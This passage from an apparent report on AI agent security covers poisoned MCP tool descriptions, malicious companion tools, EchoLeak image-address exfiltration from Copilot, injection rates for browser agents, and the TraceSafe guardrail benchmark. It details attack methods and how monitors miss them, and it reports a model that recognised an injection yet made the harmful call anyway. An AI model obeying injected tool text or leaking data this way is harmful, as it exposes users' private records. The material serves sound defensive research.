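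The protocol has changed considerably since the first warnings, but mostly in ways that leave descriptions unchecked. The July 2026 version removed the opening handshake between client and server, and each request now includes the client's identity and capabilities in `_meta` (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Annotations were introduced in March 2025, shortly before Invariant Labs' warning. A year later, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that no client displayed them in approval prompts and that most clients treated installation as the sign of trust. Five proposals for new annotations were open, including one by GitHub and OpenAI for labelling trust and sensitivity. The same post recommends network controls or sandboxing (running a program in a restricted environment) for anything that needs a guarantee, because annotations are only hints and cannot enforce one.

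### Tools that collect or alter other tools' data

*Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026) examines malicious tools that appear to help with legitimate ones. Such a tool might be presented as a way to prepare another tool's input or check its result. If the agent uses it, the malicious tool receives data meant for the other tool, or can change that data on the way.

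They tested 66 legitimate tools, 37 from LangChain and 29 from LlamaIndex, another agent framework. For each one, their program Chord generated a malicious companion and gave an agent tasks that called for the legitimate tool. It tried the companion both before and after the legitimate tool, five times in each position. Li and colleagues counted a tool as vulnerable if an attack succeeded at least once:

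| Result | Legitimate tools affected |
|---|---|
| The agent also ran the malicious companion | 50 of 66 (76%) |
| The companion collected data | 48 of 66 (73%) |
| The companion altered data | 45 of 66 (68%) |

The data at risk included home addresses, medical searches and the contents of documents. In one run, altered data caused an agent looking for Netflix's share price to look up Nike instead.

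One success in five is a low threshold, but many attacks worked far more reliably. Among the LangChain tools that could be hijacked, the median success rate was 100 percent when the companion ran first and 60 percent when it ran second. The 66 tools are not a random sample, because Li and colleagues started with 281 and left out those that needed paid accounts or a complicated set-up.

They then took ten of the vulnerable tools and repeated the attacks with four existing defences. The table shows how often the companion still collected data:

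| Defence | What it does | Companion runs first | Companion runs second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.4% | 45.8% |
| Tool filter | Removes tools that the request does not seem to need | 51.1% | 61.5% |
| Spotlighting | Marks where tool outputs begin and end | 59.0% | 40.2% |
| Injection detector | Looks for instructions in tool outputs | 50.0% | 61.5% |
| AirGap | Limits the data in tool arguments | 54.9% | 43.8% |

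None of the defences clearly helped. With only ten tools, the increases may well be due to chance. Spotlighting and the injection detector act on tool outputs, but the companion gets used because of its description. The tool filter and AirGap depend on an assessment of what the task needs, and a companion described as validating an address seems to need the address.

Li and colleagues did not test MCP servers. They argue that the attack should work there too, because MCP agents also choose tools by description and anyone can publish a server.

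### Tests with poisoned MCP servers

Shaikh and Montaruli tested MCP with 18 models, 11 agent frameworks and a plain API connection without a framework. Each agent had a legitimate server with file and web tools, a malicious server, an ordinary user request and a planted secret. Of the 45 attack scenarios, 26 used the tool description, and the others used fields such as the input schema, annotations and tool outputs.

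The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 completed runs (22.9 percent), but the secret reached the attacker's web server in only 255 (2.8 percent). In another 487, the agent contacted that server without delivering the secret. In most of the other successful runs, the agent called one of the malicious server's dummy tools, which recorded the call but could not send data anywhere. The 22.9 percent therefore mainly measures how often agents obeyed, and the 2.8 percent may understate how often a working malicious tool could steal data.

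Attack success depended most on the choice of model. Attacks succeeded in 0.4 percent of runs with Claude Fable 5, 12.4 percent with GPT-5.5 and 49.7 percent with Amazon Nova Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of them it identified the attack as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

No framework checked the descriptions, and nine of the 12 configurations had attack success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 percent. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6 percent, because it does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6 percent, because its way of running tools rarely completed the harmful call.

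Li and colleagues suggest that models with stronger reasoning are more vulnerable because they are better at recognizing how a companion tool relates to a legitimate one. When the companion tool was in first position, hijacking succeeded 75.2 percent of the time with GPT-4o and 25.9 percent with the smaller Llama 4 Scout. The low rates Shaikh and Montaruli found for the newest Claude models don't necessarily contradict this, because the attacks were different. Many of their scenarios involve a request plainly unrelated to the user's task, such as sending a secret file to an unknown address, while a companion tool offers a service that fits the task. A model could reliably refuse unrelated requests and still use a companion tool. Neither study tested the newest models on companion tools.

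Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, and all four rejected them. LangChain replied that its library should pass on a server's information exactly as supplied. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already need to control the server, and that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted.

Microsoft's argument is reasonable for a server installed on the user's own computer. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), such a server runs with the permissions of the user's account, so a malicious one may be able to read files without involving the model. The argument is weaker for a remote server. The currency converter's owner has no direct access to the mortgage firm's files, but the converter's description can influence an agent that has access.

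### What surveys of deployed servers found

Laboratory attacks do not show how common malicious descriptions are. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned source code for 14,353 of them. The scan found no tool poisoning, and Kraishan calculates that the true rate of overt cases is at most 0.027 percent.

That limit is too low, because the scanner checked for poisoning only in the tool definitions it could recover, which came from 4,238 of 13,051 code repositories. With 4,238 as the denominator, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 0.09 percent. Overt poisoning still appears rare in the registry, although a pattern search can miss disguised instructions and companion tools that look useful.

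Changes to servers were much more common. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6 percent had made a "silent" change, such as a rewritten description or a new network address under the same identifier. In 370 cases the server had moved to a different host, and the protocol does not notify users who have already installed it. Most of these moves were probably routine. The descriptions counted here are the registry's summaries of whole servers. The registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, so it cannot show how often the text that models read has changed.

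*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested running servers instead of source code. Active tests of 414 internet-facing servers in July 2026 found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, and 91.8 percent of the servers lacked OAuth, a common standard for authorising access. Of the servers confirmed in one measurement run, 41.6 percent were gone by the next run, within three days, so a server may disappear soon after a security review.

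### Proposed repairs

Pinning means the client stores a tool's definition when the user approves it and compares every later version with the stored one. If the client keeps the full text, an investigator can later see what the model read. This closes the first kind of uninspected channel, in which nobody records the content. Many designs store only a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, which can show that a definition changed but not what the earlier text was. Neither design protects against a description that was already malicious when the user approved it.

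Pinning may also produce many warnings. Among the servers that changed in Kraishan's census, the median gap between changed versions was one day. If tool definitions change nearly as often, users will probably start approving updates without reading them.

Signing allows a client to verify who issued a definition and whether anyone else has altered it. One proposal, ETDI, combines OAuth with tool definitions to prevent rug pulls. For the 370 servers that moved host, clients could use signatures to check whether the original publisher still controlled the definitions. But a malicious publisher can sign a malicious description. Signing alone also closes none of the three kinds of uninspected channel, because it does not make anyone record, read or interpret the text.

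Reviewing tool descriptions at installation closes the second kind of gap, in which nobody reads the recorded content, but only for the text present that day. Li and colleagues found that some tools load their descriptions from a remote server when they start, so a reviewer who reads only the installed code may never see the final text. The client therefore has to review the definitions the server sends, and then pin them.

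Automatic review takes little effort but misses a lot. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 ordinary descriptions, six of which only referred the model to a related tool.

Showing users the full text also closes the second kind, provided that they read it. If each description has at least three sentences, as Anthropic recommends, the user of an agent with 40 tools has to read at least 120 sentences, not counting input schemas. Display does little about the third kind, in which the checker cannot interpret the text, because a description may contain invisible characters or a language that the user does not know. Even a user who understands every word of a companion tool's description can't tell what the server will do with the data.

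Closing the third kind requires checking the description against the data in an actual call. Guardrail products and gateways that track labels across MCP calls, both covered in later sections, attempt parts of this. Fixing tool definitions also leaves tool outputs unchecked, so a server can keep its approved description and put the malicious instruction in a result.

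## Microsoft 365 Copilot: images and links as ways in and out

Private data can also leave through the final answer, the part of agent traffic that checks cover most often. If an answer contains a picture from another website, the user's program usually downloads the picture as soon as it displays the answer. The download request contains the picture's web address, and the model may have put private data in that address.

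In 2025, the security company Aim Security showed that an outsider could exploit this in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, by e-mailing an employee. Microsoft fixed the flaw, named EchoLeak, before the details became public, and it knew of no customer whose data had been stolen.

Images can also carry outside instructions to an agent, because many agents read screenshots. In Anthropic's September 2026 tests, attacks on a browser agent succeeded in 2.64 percent of attempts without safeguards and in no attempts with safeguards, but the attacks had been developed against an older model.

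### How displaying an answer sends data

Suppose the mortgage firm's assistant answers a question about a property visit and adds a picture of the weather forecast, with this invented address:

```
https://pictures.example/weather.png?city=Leeds
```

`pictures.example` is the host, the server that receives the request. The rest of the address names a file and gives a value, `Leeds`, which the server needs to choose the picture. The employee's program sends the whole address to the host and displays a picture of clouds. The host's owner can record that somebody asked about Leeds.

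The model writes the address the same way it writes the rest of the answer. If it wrote a client's name instead of the city, the program would send the name. A link works similarly, except that the program normally sends nothing until the user clicks.

An address of 2,000 characters drawn from 64 symbols can carry 2,000 × log₂ 64 = 12,000 bits, or about 1,500 characters of ordinary text, which is enough for a short medical history. The choice of a meeting slot conveys only about 6.3 bits.

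The user's program makes the download request after the model has finished, without a tool call, so a guardrail on tool calls has nothing to inspect. The trace may contain the address but no record that anything was sent to it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public sources, that Copilot could not send e-mail on its own. An agent with no tool for sending messages can still send data if a program displays its answers.

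### EchoLeak

Copilot answers questions using the e-mails and files that an employee can open. In Aim's demonstration, Copilot retrieved an outsider's e-mail along with the firm's material, and an image address in its answer then carried private data out. Security researchers call such an attack zero-click because the employee only has to use Copilot normally.

Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft made the first repairs in April and fully repaired the flaw on its servers in May. Microsoft and Aim published their accounts on 11 June.

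Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). According to the public vulnerability record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), both ratings assume a serious loss of confidentiality from an attack that requires no account and no action by the user. Microsoft also assumed that the harm could extend beyond the vulnerable component and include minor changes to data.

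Microsoft's advisory, copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as not exploited and requiring no action from customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Customers can do little to confirm this because Copilot is a hosted service and Microsoft probably holds most of the relevant records.

Copilot already had three kinds of check that together failed to stop the attack: a classifier that looked for prompt injection in incoming text, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a content security policy, a browser rule that limits the hosts from which a page may load content. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft has since started removing embedded images and some links from incoming outside content, and has added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts.

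Reddy and Gujral overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they call it the first known case of prompt injection used to steal data from a production system. The only known theft using EchoLeak was a demonstration. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, had already seen the same class of attack in a dozen products. He attributes it to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, from February 2024, that required the user to click a link. Microsoft fixed it that July.

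In a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and can read a connected mailbox, the agent itself visited a web address that contained data from the mailbox, so the attack did not depend on displaying anything. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the request came from the provider's servers, so it might not appear in records from the user's browser or the employer's computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after receiving the report, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

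### Text inside images

A computer-use agent operates a desktop by looking at screenshots and sending mouse clicks and keystrokes. A browser agent does the same within a web browser but may also read a page's text directly. Other agents accept scanned letters or photographs. All of these agents can read words that a text filter misses, like those in the mortgage client's scanned letter.

Screenshots also remove the boundaries between sources. A tool output normally has separate fields, so a filter can treat an e-mail's body differently from the mail program's own menus. In a screenshot, the e-mail, the menus and an advertisement are all one image, so the filter would first have to work out which words came from an outsider.

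The consequences depend on what else the agent can access. Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which prevents one website from reading another's data. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, a prompt injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site. An employee who opened an unfamiliar page in one of these four browsers could expose a client record open in another tab.

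### Injection rates for browser and computer-use agents

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report published on 1 September, gives attack success rates for browser and computer-use agents. The browser test had 110 scenarios, with 10 attempts at each. Its agents encountered the attacks in screenshots or in text taken from the page, and the published rates combine the two. The computer-use test had 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, and its attacker was trained on the same scenarios.

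Anthropic tested two safeguards. Probes check tool results before the model acts on them and flag content that resembles an injected instruction, and auto mode adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 come from Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5, which used 129 browser scenarios.

| Model | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode | Computer use, no probes | Computer use, with probes |
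|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% | 2.50% | 1.93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% | 2.25% | 1.46% |

These are shares of attempts, and an attacker who can try repeatedly has better odds. Without safeguards, 31.5 percent of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios (63 percent). For Fable 5.1, 2.64 percent of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 10 of 110 scenarios. Anthropic notes that its browser product always runs probes, so the configuration without safeguards exists only for testing.

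Finding no vulnerable scenarios among 110 is encouraging, but it does not show that the problem is solved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested after the July results that it might be, while noting OpenAI's view that a full solution may never exist. If a fraction *p* of comparable scenarios were vulnerable, the chance of finding none in 110 would be (1 − *p*)¹¹⁰. That chance is still 5 percent when *p* is 2.7 percent, so the test cannot rule out a vulnerability rate that high.

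A more serious limitation is that Anthropic developed the September browser attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reused them on the newer ones. An attacker who could practise against Fable 5.1 with auto mode might do better. In Anthropic's coding tests, the success rate against Opus 5 without probes rose from 2.68 to 90.93 percent in the same 40 scenarios when the security company Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. With probes, it rose from 0.39 to 18.21 percent.

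The probes also appear to help less when an agent works from the screen. For the three models in the table whose computer-use rate fell, probes cut successful attacks by 23 to 35 percent in computer use and by 70 to 75 percent in coding. The tests used different scenarios, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with injected instructions being harder to detect on a screen than in ordinary text. Auto mode's much larger effect in the browser may come mostly from its check on outgoing actions, but Anthropic did not publish separate browser results for each safeguard.

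In an independent benchmark by Gray Swan, built with the British and American government AI institutes, computer use was again the weak point. Within 15 attempts, an attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1 percent of the time in computer use, 0.3 percent in coding and 0.0 percent with ordinary tools. These runs had no safeguards specific to prompt injection. Across all three settings, the rate was 1.0 percent for Fable 5.1 and 9.2 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Most of the other models had rates between 24 and 53 percent.

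One of Anthropic's other safeguards may have made its browser agent easier to attack. When a classifier detects possible misuse in cybersecurity or biology, the session switches from Fable 5.1 to an older model. This happened in about 16 percent of the browser attempts without injection safeguards, including 21 of the 29 that succeeded. Roughly 12 percent of the attempts that switched models succeeded, compared with 0.9 percent of the rest, though the attacks in those sessions may also have been more effective to begin with.

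Progress in 2026 has nevertheless been fast. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 published in February, a single attack on a computer-use agent succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. After 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Companies are harder to compare. When VentureBeat reviewed four companies' safety documents around the middle of the year, only Anthropic's included a browser test. OpenAI's covered only connectors, which link a model to outside services, and Google had published no injection rates for Gemini 3.

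### Repairs for outgoing addresses

A list of permitted hosts restricts the user's program to loading images from servers the firm has approved. In the weather example, the program would not contact `pictures.example`, so the address would never leave the firm. But useful pictures and links from other hosts disappear until somebody adds those hosts to the list. The firm must also trust every host on the list with anything a model might write in an address.

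Reddy and Gujral suggest removing values such as `city=Leeds` even from permitted links. This leaves less room for private data, but many legitimate addresses stop working without their values. The weather server, for example, would no longer receive the name of the city to show. OpenAI's Safe Url check is less restrictive but has to detect the private data first. FIDES, described in a later section, can avoid having to detect it by treating outside links as public channels under its policy.

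Another option is for the program to show a placeholder with the full address and download the image only if the user asks. This turns a zero-click leak into one that needs a click, which helps only if the user understands the address. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon went further with its assistant Amazon Q for Business, which had a similar flaw, and stopped displaying links altogether. This removes a convenient way for users to open the sources of an answer. Neither change would have stopped the attack on Deep Research, where the agent visited the address itself.

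A signed proxy is a server that downloads images on the user's behalf, but only from addresses with a valid cryptographic signature and an expiry time. A model cannot produce a valid signature by writing an address. The protection fails if the signing service automatically signs any address the model writes, so the firm has to sign approved images separately. It also has to run another server that handles every image.

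Reddy and Gujral expect a list of permitted hosts, a strict content security policy and a signed proxy each to stop a zero-click leak, but they expect scanning outgoing text for private data to fail. They ran no experiments, and their ratings are not entirely consistent. In their table, they rate using only internal sources by default as ineffective against a zero-click leak, but in their text they write that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used e-mails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. Such a rule would make Copilot much less useful to the mortgage firm, whose clients and brokers are all outsiders.

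### Repairs for incoming images

Text recognition converts the words in an image into text that an existing filter can check. For the scanned letter in the mortgage firm's client file, the filter would receive the same sentences as the model. Recognition has to run on every new image, so an agent that takes 50 screenshots during a task needs 50 passes. It can also miss small, faint or distorted words that the model reads correctly.

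Even with perfect recognition, the filter still has difficulty telling an attack from normal text, because screens are full of legitimate instructions such as "click Continue" or "enter your password". A stricter filter will let fewer attacks through but interrupt more ordinary work.

A classifier that reads images directly can use layout as well as words. It might detect that an instruction appears inside an advertisement rather than in the program's own window. But the firm has to pay for another model to examine each screenshot, and the check delays the agent. The classifier may also misread the same image that misled the agent, or be misled by the text it is supposed to detect.

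Anthropic pairs its probes with a classifier for outgoing tool calls, so that an attack has to get past both. The classifier can block a harmful action even if the instruction that caused it went undetected. Anthropic's browser results do not include a rate of wrongly blocked actions, so they do not show how much legitimate work auto mode prevents.

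## TraceSafe and product guardrails: what they read in tool calls

A firm that builds an agent can add guardrails from OpenAI, Amazon or a security company instead of training its own classifiers as Anthropic did. It can also record the agent's activity with standard monitoring software. But the three products compared below read or record tool arguments only if a developer sets them up to do so.

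Adding the missing check may not be enough. TraceSafe, a benchmark published in April 2026, tested 20 guardrails on traces of tool calls. When asked to label traces safe or unsafe, most guardrails either missed most of the unsafe traces or flagged most of the harmless ones.

### What three products check by default

The OpenAI Agents SDK, a software library for building agents, offers input, output and tool guardrails, but the developer has to add each one. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output. If the mortgage firm's assistant had a coordinator and a scheduling agent, an input guardrail would read the employee's request to the coordinator but not what the coordinator passed to the scheduling agent.

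Only a tool guardrail could read the `notes` argument before the invitation goes out. Tool guardrails run before and after function tools, which developers define in their own code. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, they don't run on several other tools, including tools hosted by OpenAI and the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. A later version of the page adds handoffs, in which one agent passes the work to another. It also says that an agent used as a tool has no direct setting for these guardrails, and OpenAI still describes this as the case. For shell commands and sensitive MCP actions, OpenAI recommends human approval, which pauses the run until somebody accepts or rejects the call.

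Buying another company's guard does not necessarily fill these gaps. Arcjet's guard attaches to the SDK's function tools but excludes hosted tools, MCP, agents used as tools, and computer and shell tools (*OpenAI Agents agent guard*).

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, offers a service called Amazon Bedrock for running language models. Bedrock's guardrails check the prompt before each model call and the response afterwards. In *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, AWS acknowledges that tool arguments pass through unchecked and that outside data can influence the agent before the guardrails evaluate that data. It therefore supplies sample code that adds checks before the agent starts, before each tool call and after each tool call.

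OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the name and description of each tool that runs, but makes the tool's arguments and results opt-in. Prompts and model outputs are also opt-in, because they are often sensitive and large. This default is reasonable for privacy, since logs leaked even more often than tool arguments in AgentLeak. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the main record.

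Recording the full list of tools given to the model is also opt-in, so a default record would omit the description of a poisoned tool that the agent never called, such as the currency converter.

| Field | OpenAI Agents SDK guardrails (November 2026) | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails (undated post) | OpenTelemetry records (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | First agent only, if added | Checked once enabled | Opt-in |
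| Tool descriptions | No guardrail type for them | Not stated | Tools that run; full list opt-in |
| Tool arguments | Function tools only, if added | Need added code | Opt-in |
| Tool outputs | Function tools only, if added | Need added code | Opt-in |
| Messages between agents | Handoffs skip tool guardrails | Not checked at the tool level | Opt-in |
| Final answer | Last agent only, if added | Checked once enabled | Opt-in |

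These defaults can change quickly. The OpenTelemetry conventions were still in development in April, and according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, they now have their own repository.

### Missing checks and weak checks

AWS's sample code shows how a developer can add a check and still miss the content. Before a tool call, the code goes through the arguments and sends each one to the guardrail if it is a string of text. It skips lists and nested objects. In the original booking, `notes` is a string, so the guardrail would receive the sentence about Dana Reyes's depression. But suppose the calendar company reorganised its tool so that the call looked like this invented example:

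```json
{
  "name": "book_meeting",
  "arguments": {
    "attendees": [
      {"name": "Dana Reyes", "type": "client"},
      {"name": "Outside broker", "type": "external"}
    ],
    "details": {
      "time": "2026-12-14T10:00",
      "notes": ["Refinancing", "In treatment for depression since March"]
    }
  }
}
```

Neither argument is a string now, so the code would send nothing to the guardrail and the booking would go ahead. The code for tool outputs reads only blocks of text, so it would also skip the scanned letter in the client's file. A sample guardrail in OpenAI's documentation is even narrower, searching only the `text` argument for a prefix that marks some secret keys.

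Both samples are meant as starting points, and a programmer could easily make the AWS code read nested text. Interpreting the text is harder because the AWS code sends each string separately, without the recipients or the user's request. A guardrail that receives only "In treatment for depression since March" cannot distinguish a message to a broker from one to the client's doctor.

Sending the whole call gives the classifier the recipients, but one trained on conversation may still miss the problem. In a chat, a threat or a request for dangerous instructions is usually recognisable from its words. Every phrase in the booking above is harmless on its own, and the problem comes from how the fields combine. The classifier has to link `notes` to the invitation, identify one attendee as an outsider, and find in the tool description that attendees receive the invitation by e-mail. It then has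 to compare these facts with the original request, which contained nothing about health. The relevant pieces of text may be thousands of characters apart, separated by brackets, field names and descriptions of tools that the agent never calls.

### How TraceSafe makes unsafe traces

To measure how well guardrails cope with such material, *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started with harmless traces. Five models ran multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, and the researchers kept only the fully correct runs. A program then introduced one fault at a time. It first checked that the fault made sense at that step, then edited the request, the tool definitions or the trace, and cut off everything after the edited step. The guardrail therefore had to judge a call that had not yet run.

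The benchmark has 12 kinds of fault, with 90 traces of each:

| Domain | Faults |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An instruction in a tool description; an instruction in a tool output |
| Privacy leakage | The user's personal data, an API key (a password for software) or internal data sent to a tool that does not need it |
| Hallucination | An ambiguous argument, a non-existent tool, an invented value, an unrequested argument or a missing data type |
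| Interface inconsistency | An outdated tool offered beside the current one; a description that contradicts the tool's name |

Because the program makes each edit, the researchers know exactly which step is unsafe and why. The drawback is that the privacy cases are unusually clear, because Chen and colleagues chose tools with no possible use for the leaked data, such as a weather tool that receives an API key. Background information about a client could plausibly be useful in a calendar invitation, so a guardrail that does well on TraceSafe may do worse on the mortgage firm's booking.

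A cybersecurity firm helped the researchers audit ten traces of each kind. The researchers do not guarantee that every trace labeled harmless would be safe in every setting, so a few of the apparent false alarms may be justified.

### Detection and false alarms

The researchers tested 13 general language models instructed to act as guards and seven specialised guardrails. The table gives results for six of the 20, one of them twice. All figures are percentages of traces. Only some guardrails received definitions of the 12 faults. Qwen3-14B had to choose between "benign" and the four domains.

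| Guardrail | Injection in tool description | Injection in tool output | Personal data leak | API key leak | Internal data leak | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, no definitions | 3 | 2 | 100 | 35 | 0 | 2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B, no definitions | 5 | 9 | 68 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B, with definitions | 20 | 85 | 89 | 37 | 36 | 14 |
| Google Cloud's guardrail, no definitions | 100 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 83 | 80 |
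| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, with definitions | 87 | 100 | 42 | 33 | 44 | 36 |
| GPT-5 mini, no definitions | 79 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 91 | 83 |
| Qwen3-14B, choosing a domain | 58 | 100 | 96 | 80 | 48 | 16 |

Llama Guard flagged 3 percent of traces with a poisoned tool description and 2 percent of harmless ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two. A firm that used it to screen tool descriptions could truthfully report that it checked every description, yet miss almost all the poisoned ones. The same model caught every leak of the user's personal data. The difference arises partly because specialised guardrails often check for a fixed list of harms, and can miss a fault that is not on the list however well the model interprets the trace.

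Google Cloud's guardrail and GPT-5 mini caught nearly all the injections and leaks, but only because they flagged nearly everything. Amazon's figures come from only about 20 to 26 traces per fault, so its 42 percent figure for personal data could be off by roughly 20 points either way.

The most balanced result came from Qwen3-14B. Asked only whether a trace was safe, it flagged 88 percent of the unsafe traces and 86 percent of the harmless ones. When it had to choose a domain, it still identified 83 percent of the unsafe traces correctly, and its false alarms fell to 16 percent. (These averages for unsafe traces come from the 12 separate detection rates, because the averages that Chen and colleagues print appear to include harmless traces.)

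The improvement from more detailed categories was largely confined to the four Qwen3 models, although Chen and colleagues conclude that such categories help models in general. None of the other nine general models reached 60 percent balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe traces caught and the share of harmless traces passed. Flagging traces at random would score 50 percent. When GPT-5 mini had to choose a domain, its false alarm rate fell from 83 to about 13 percent, but its detection rate also fell, from 92 to 10 percent.

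### What predicted success

Chen and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is understanding structured data. Across models, TraceSafe scores correlated at 0.80 with scores on a test of finding false statements in text written from structured data. They correlated at 0.63 with scores on a coding benchmark and at only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training.

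This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. If the comparison covered the 13 general models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.94 for the structured-data test and from −0.52 to 0.59 for jailbreak resistance. The intervals overlap, so the real difference could be much smaller than it looks. Granite Guardian's results suggest a second obstacle. Giving it definitions of the faults raised its detection of injections in tool outputs from 9 to 85 percent on the same JSON. The model could evidently read enough of the structure to find these attacks once it was told what to look for.

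The abstract also states that general models consistently outperform specialised guardrails. Chen and colleagues' evidence for this is stronger when the models choose a category, although few of the specialised guardrails could take that test. When the models gave a plain verdict without definitions, Llama Guard had higher balanced accuracy than most of the general models, because those models flagged so many harmless traces. Model size was also a poor predictor of accuracy. When choosing a domain, the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters had 81 percent balanced accuracy, while the one with 32 billion had 77 percent.

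Models were more accurate on traces of 15 or more steps than on traces of five. Chen and colleagues suggest that tool definitions dominate a short trace, while a long one contains more of the agent's behaviour. But in TraceSafe the unsafe call always comes at the end of the trace. This matches the task of a guardrail that checks each call as it happens, but it makes the results weak evidence of how well a monitor would find one bad call in the middle of a finished trace.

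Most of the general models were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5.4 mini, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better. Researchers have also begun to train guards directly on tool calls. In *ToolSafe* (2026), Mou, Xue and colleagues built TS-Guard, which receives the user's request, the history of the run and the proposed call. It judges whether the request is harmful and whether the call is linked to an outside attack, then decides whether the call is safe. They report that their system cut harmful tool calls by 65 percent on average. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes AgentDoG as a guard trained on complete agent traces.

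### The cost of checking every call

Even a fairly accurate guardrail produces mostly false alarms when unsafe calls are rare. Suppose one call in 1,000 is unsafe, and a guardrail performs like Qwen3-14B, catching 83 percent of unsafe calls and wrongly flagging 16 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 calls, it would flag 83 of the 100 unsafe ones and almost 16,000 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 200 would be correct. The 16 percent figure comes from about 80 harmless traces and could be off by eight points, but even at 8 percent there would be nearly 100 false alarms for each correct one.

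If the guardrail blocks every flagged call, much ordinary work stops. If it asks a person instead, that person will soon learn that nearly all the alarms are false. Datadog, a monitoring company, lets customers adjust the sensitivity of its guardrail, AI Guard, but a more lenient setting also misses more attacks.

The delay is easier to measure. Matsuzaki, in *Securing AI agents*, tested AI Guard on an agent that read a bug report containing a hidden instruction to fetch a dummy password. AI Guard evaluated the prompt, each tool call, each tool output and the final answer. With two tool calls, that made six checks:

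| Check | Delay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 1.83 s | Safe |
| Call to read the bug report | 1.88 s | Safe |
| Text of the bug report | 1.46 s | Unsafe |
| Call to fetch the password | 2.16 s | Unsafe |
| The password returned | 1.56 s | Unsafe |
| Final answer | 1.55 s | Unsafe |

The checks took 10.4 seconds in total. Matsuzaki had turned off blocking to follow the attack to its end. With blocking on, the third check could have withheld the malicious text after about five seconds. This was one run of one attack and does not show how often the checks raise false alarms. An agent that makes *n* tool calls one after another needs 2*n* + 2 checks. At the same average of about 1.7 seconds per check, twenty calls would add about 73 seconds.

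Developers can reduce the delay by running the check while the agent works. The OpenAI Agents SDK does this by default with input guardrails. OpenAI warns that the agent may already have run tools by the time the guardrail is triggered, so the mortgage firm's invitation could reach the broker's inbox before the check finishes. Some AI companies review their own agents' traces afterwards, which avoids the delay, but by then the agent has already acted.

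Checking fewer fields also saves time. Matsuzaki suggests that new customers start with tool outputs and final answers. This could catch the injected sentence in the client's file. But if the model disclosed the client's illness without any injected instruction, no check could detect it until after the booking, when the invitation had already gone out. AWS instead recommends combining model-based checks with fast fixed rules, such as lists of permitted values. A rule that allowed only approved recipients could stop a booking with an unknown broker almost instantly, but it could not check what the notes reveal to an approved recipient.

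A guardrail can also time out or fail. For security work, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed", which means refusing the call when the review is unavailable. This prevents unreviewed calls from leaking data, but an outage at the guardrail's provider also stops the agent.

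## FIDES: labels that decide which tool calls are allowed

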